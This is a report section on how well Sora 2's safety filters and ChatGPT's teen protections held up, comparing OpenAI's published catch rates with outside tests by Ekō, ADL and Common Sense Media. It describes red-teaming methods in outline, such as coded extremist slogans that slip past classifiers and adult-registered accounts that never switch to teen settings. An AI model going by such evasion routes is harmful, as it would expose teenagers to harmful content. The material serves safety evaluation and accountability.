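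Automatic placement answers part of the criticism, since the content filter no longer depends on a parent. But the software has to recognize a teenager, and in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers' accounts with adult birth dates never switched over. Parents also still have to link accounts to set quiet hours or receive alerts, which now also cover eating disorders. All three experts Engadget interviewed called the linking requirement a weakness. OpenAI has kept it, and according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company defended its linking process again in October.

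## What OpenAI's figures and outside tests showed

OpenAI published one set of measurements of Sora's safety filters, in the system card it released on launch day. It reported that the filters blocked at least 95% of unsafe videos in every category. Three outside groups tested Sora 2 that autumn and got results that look far worse. The filters themselves may explain some of the gap, but much of it comes from differences in what each tester counted.

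### The catch rates

To test the app's filters, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts that testers had written to get forbidden content out of the model. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to carry out any request, and graded the resulting videos. It then ran those videos through the filters. For each category, it reported the share of unsafe videos the filters blocked (the catch rate) and the share of harmless videos they let through.

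| Category | Catch rate | Harmless videos let through | Chance that at least one of ten unsafe videos passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 33% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 40% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% | 37% |
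| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 28% |

The last column is our calculation from OpenAI's catch rates and assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. At a catch rate of 95.10%, about 49 of every 1,000 unsafe violent videos get past the filters, compared with three in 1,000 for self-harm. The chance that the filters stop ten unsafe violent videos in a row is 0.951 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one gets through.

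Real attempts aren't independent. A teenager who retypes a blocked prompt will probably be blocked again, while one who rewords it has learned something from the refusal and may have better odds. The 40% is therefore a rough guide to how quickly a small failure rate adds up for a persistent user, and it has little bearing on a user who never tries.

Stricter filters also tend to block more harmless videos. Self-harm had the highest catch rate and also the most false alarms, with the filters blocking 54 of every 1,000 harmless videos. Suppose users try to make a million videos and 10,000 of them are violent enough to break the rules. At OpenAI's rates, the filters would stop 9,510 of those and miss 490, but they would also block about 29,700 harmless videos. The true number of harmless videos blocked would be lower if OpenAI tested the filters on borderline clips, which are harder to judge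 than ordinary videos. A company can reasonably accept more false alarms for 14-year-olds than for adults, and OpenAI said it did so.

The table doesn't separate teen accounts from adult ones, and OpenAI published no measurement of its tighter thresholds for teens or the stricter ones it applied to the feed, so it is unknown how well the teen thresholds worked. The figures also cover only the check on finished videos. Users had to get past the prompt filter first, so the complete system, with teen settings on, may well have caught more than 95.10% of violent videos.

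Other omissions make the table less reassuring. It has no row for drugs, bullying or dangerous challenges, and none for eating disorders unless OpenAI counted them as self-harm. OpenAI also didn't say how many prompts it used for each row. It promised to keep tuning the filters but does not appear to have published later figures.

### Harmful videos on teen accounts

Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, published the only test found for this report that used accounts registered to teenagers and counted the harmful videos they produced. Its researchers opened four new accounts as 13- and 14-year-old boys and girls, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. With simple prompts, they made 22 videos that Ekō judged harmful. These showed teenagers taking drugs, young people with guns in public and in school hallways, and scenes that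 Ekō interpreted as suggesting self-harm. Some prompts that didn't mention race produced videos of armed or aggressive Black boys.

The 22 videos that Ekō's researchers got past the filters mean little without the number of attempts. If the filters caught unsafe attempts at the rate OpenAI reported for violence, the researchers would have needed about 450 of them to get 22 videos through. If they made far fewer, the filters did worse on Ekō's material than on OpenAI's.

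Ekō's statement doesn't give the number of attempts. The only available rate seems to be in a personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, which reports that Ekō got harmful content 61% of the time. That would mean about 36 attempts, and at OpenAI's violence rate about two of them would have got through. Luck can't explain the difference between two and 22. But the 61% is second-hand, from a critic of the app, and the post doesn't explain what counted as an attempt. If the researchers reworded a prompt five times and counted it once, the true rate was much lower.

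Definitions probably explain part of the gap. OpenAI's table has no row for drug use, and a boy holding a gun in a school corridor may not count as the kind of violence or gore OpenAI graded. One of Ekō's self-harm examples was an image of a pistol next to a girl taking drugs, which another reviewer might have classed differently. But Ekō said that all of the material broke OpenAI's usage policies and its rules for the feed, and the table contains no evidence that the filters were good at catching it.

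Ekō had reasons to look for failures. It released the findings on 21 November 2025, weeks after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved OpenAI's restructuring, and used them to argue that regulators should step in. But Futurism described stills from the videos, and a campaigner's motives don't change what the app produced. A more serious weakness is that Ekō doesn't seem to have tried the same prompts on adult accounts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the teen settings blocked, if anything.

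No reply from OpenAI to Ekō's findings seems to be public.

### What the feed recommended

Ekō also reported that the app showed its teen accounts antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations within minutes of sign-up, before the researchers had made anything. The report documented simulated sexual violence as well. flyingpenguin gives the period as three hours of browsing rather than minutes, but that may be the length of the whole session.

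This result is more damaging than the 22 videos because getting a filter to fail takes some effort, while users of these accounts only had to open the app to see the clips. OpenAI said at launch that it aimed to make the feed suitable for under-18s on every account, so a teenager's account should have been the least likely to show such clips.

Some of the clips appeared on a page called "Latest" rather than in "For You", according to Futurism. If "Latest" just listed new posts, the ranking system hadn't picked those clips for a teenager, but the safety filters had still let them through. Ekō's published findings don't include the total number of clips the researchers watched, so it's unclear whether a handful of disturbing videos is a serious failure, as it would be among 50 clips, or close to what OpenAI's own catch rates would lead us to expect, as it would be among 5,000.

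### A test with a known number of prompts

The best check on OpenAI's numbers comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, though its test wasn't about teenagers. Between August and early October 2025, ADL ran the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts through four video generators. In *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, ADL reported that Sora 2 refused the most, 30 of the 50. Google's Veo 3 refused ten, a model from Hedra refused two, and the first Sora refused none.

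Sora 2 made videos for 20 of ADL's 50 prompts, or 40%. At OpenAI's catch rate of 96.82% for extremism and hate, one or two videos would be expected.

The two figures have different denominators. OpenAI took videos it had graded as unsafe and measured how many its filters stopped. ADL started from prompts and counted every resulting video as a failure, however closely it followed the request. Many of ADL's prompts also used coded slogans and references that extremists use to get past moderators. For example, a classifier that can't link an obscure number to a network that exploits children will treat a cartoon child wearing that number on a T-shirt as harmless. In that case, Sora 2 also added unrequested cheerful dialogue praising the number.

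On the other hand, ADL's results may have made Sora 2 look slightly safer than it was, because OpenAI had already seen some of the prompts. ADL had shared them after testing the first Sora, as outside testers should, and Sora 2 refused several of them.

ADL's article doesn't give the ages on its accounts, so the 40% can't be treated as a failure rate for teen accounts. The article also includes no response from OpenAI. Still, the figure makes a high failure rate in Ekō's test easier to believe. When outsiders choose prompts based on what worries them, the filters seem to miss much more than one in 20.

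### Common Sense Media's rating

On 23 October 2025, Common Sense Media rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers and advised them not to use it. ChatGPT, which it assessed at the same time, received a rating one step less severe, "High Risk".

Common Sense Media's researchers test a product while posing as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers. They then judge it against eight principles, such as keeping children safe and using data responsibly, and consider how likely and how serious each harm would be. The group's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five possible ratings: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable. In the current version of its grid, a "severe" harm is rated "Unacceptable" even if it is "infrequent", while a harm one class below must be "probable" for the same rating.

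If Common Sense Media used a similar grid in 2025, its rating doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures. The app could get the worst rating even if a filter stopped 99% of videos about suicide, because the group would count the remaining 1% as severe. The rating is a judgment about whether teenagers should use the product. In an older version of its method page, Common Sense Media called its results for generative AI "imperfect and directional".

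Three of its findings bear directly on the teen protections.

Common Sense Media warned that teenagers who shared a cameo would lose control of their likeness, since friends could put them into scenes they had never agreed to. The cameo's owner could delete such videos inside the app, so the warning was a little overstated, but it was about right once a copy had left the app. Titania Jordan of Bark Technologies, which sells parental-control software, made the same complaint in Good Morning America's *What parents need to know about Sora, the generative AI video app* (2025).

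It also found that Sora would treat suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and risky behavior in a cheerful, playful style, without offering crisis resources or warnings. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's figures, in which self-harm was the best category, at 99.70%. A likely explanation is that a grader looking for injuries or methods would pass a cheerful cartoon about not wanting to be alive, because it shows neither. If so, the catch rate could be accurate even if the kind of video that worried the group wasn't caught. A helpline number might also have helped a teenager in trouble more than a refusal.

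The group called the three parental controls minimal, and OpenAI's own list of settings supports that description. But ChatGPT compares less favorably with Sora than the ratings suggest. In the group's tests, ChatGPT's self-harm alerts often took more than 24 hours to reach parents.

The announcement omits how many prompts the researchers ran on Sora and how often the filters failed, and the detailed assessment behind it no longer seems easy to find. Common Sense Media also lists Meta AI as "Unacceptable", the same bottom rating it gave Sora.

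The group had advised OpenAI on ChatGPT's parental controls, which might have inclined it to rate ChatGPT more kindly than Sora. It also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In January 2026, the group and OpenAI jointly backed a child-safety measure that merged two competing ballot initiatives (Common Sense Media, 2026). However, the group told teenagers to stay off OpenAI's newest app three weeks after launch, which it probably would not have done if it were eager to please the company.

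When ABC News asked about Sora's safety in early November, after the rating came out, OpenAI pointed to its website, which described the app as "built with safety from the start", Good Morning America reported. The website listed the teen safeguards, and OpenAI gave much the same list again in March 2026. The list doesn't address the claim that those safeguards fail, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have disputed any particular finding about Sora or offered figures for teen accounts.

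### A later test of ChatGPT

A year later, the same group tested ChatGPT for Teens, and this time OpenAI disputed the results. The test covered a chatbot and took place after Sora had closed, so it is evidence about how OpenAI's teen protections developed but can't show how Sora performed. However, it is much better documented.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product "Unacceptable". The group's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before the teen version launched and half after. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed. Child psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after. It urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in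 94% of cases after the launch, up from 87%.

To check the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks triggered four alerts in total, two of which arrived hours or days late.

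OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls had finished activating, which made the findings "inaccurate". It told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to say so. The group found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less. It stood by its interpretation but didn't publish how many accounts were in each category. OpenAI's objection is a good one for the accounts linked more recently, but it doesn't explain the results from the others. Parents who linked accounts because of an immediate crisis would also have wanted to know about the delay.

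The objection doesn't apply to the result most relevant to Sora, that accounts with adult birth dates never moved to the teen version. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school, locker combinations and summer camp. Some said outright that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged the age. If OpenAI did use age prediction on Sora in early 2026, this result suggests it would have found few teenagers with adult accounts, unless the software was somehow better at the start.

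### Where the results can be compared

OpenAI wrote that some violations would get past its safeguards, and every outside tester found some. But nobody showed that the filters did nothing, and Sora 2 beat its competitors by a wide margin in ADL's test.

The disagreement is over how much harmful content got past Sora 2's filters, and the tests can't settle it because they measured different things. OpenAI measured how many unsafe videos its filters stopped, using a test set it had assembled and graded itself. ADL chose its own prompts and counted how many Sora 2 refused. Ekō showed that a 13-year-old's account could make and receive harmful videos, and Common Sense Media judged whether the risk was acceptable for teenagers.

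Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusals for the same prompts on teen and adult accounts, which would be needed to show what the teen settings added. OpenAI could have run this test quickly. Nobody seems to have published a test of the scrolling pause or the limits on adult contact either, and there are no published figures on how often real teenagers on Sora came across the videos these groups were worried about.
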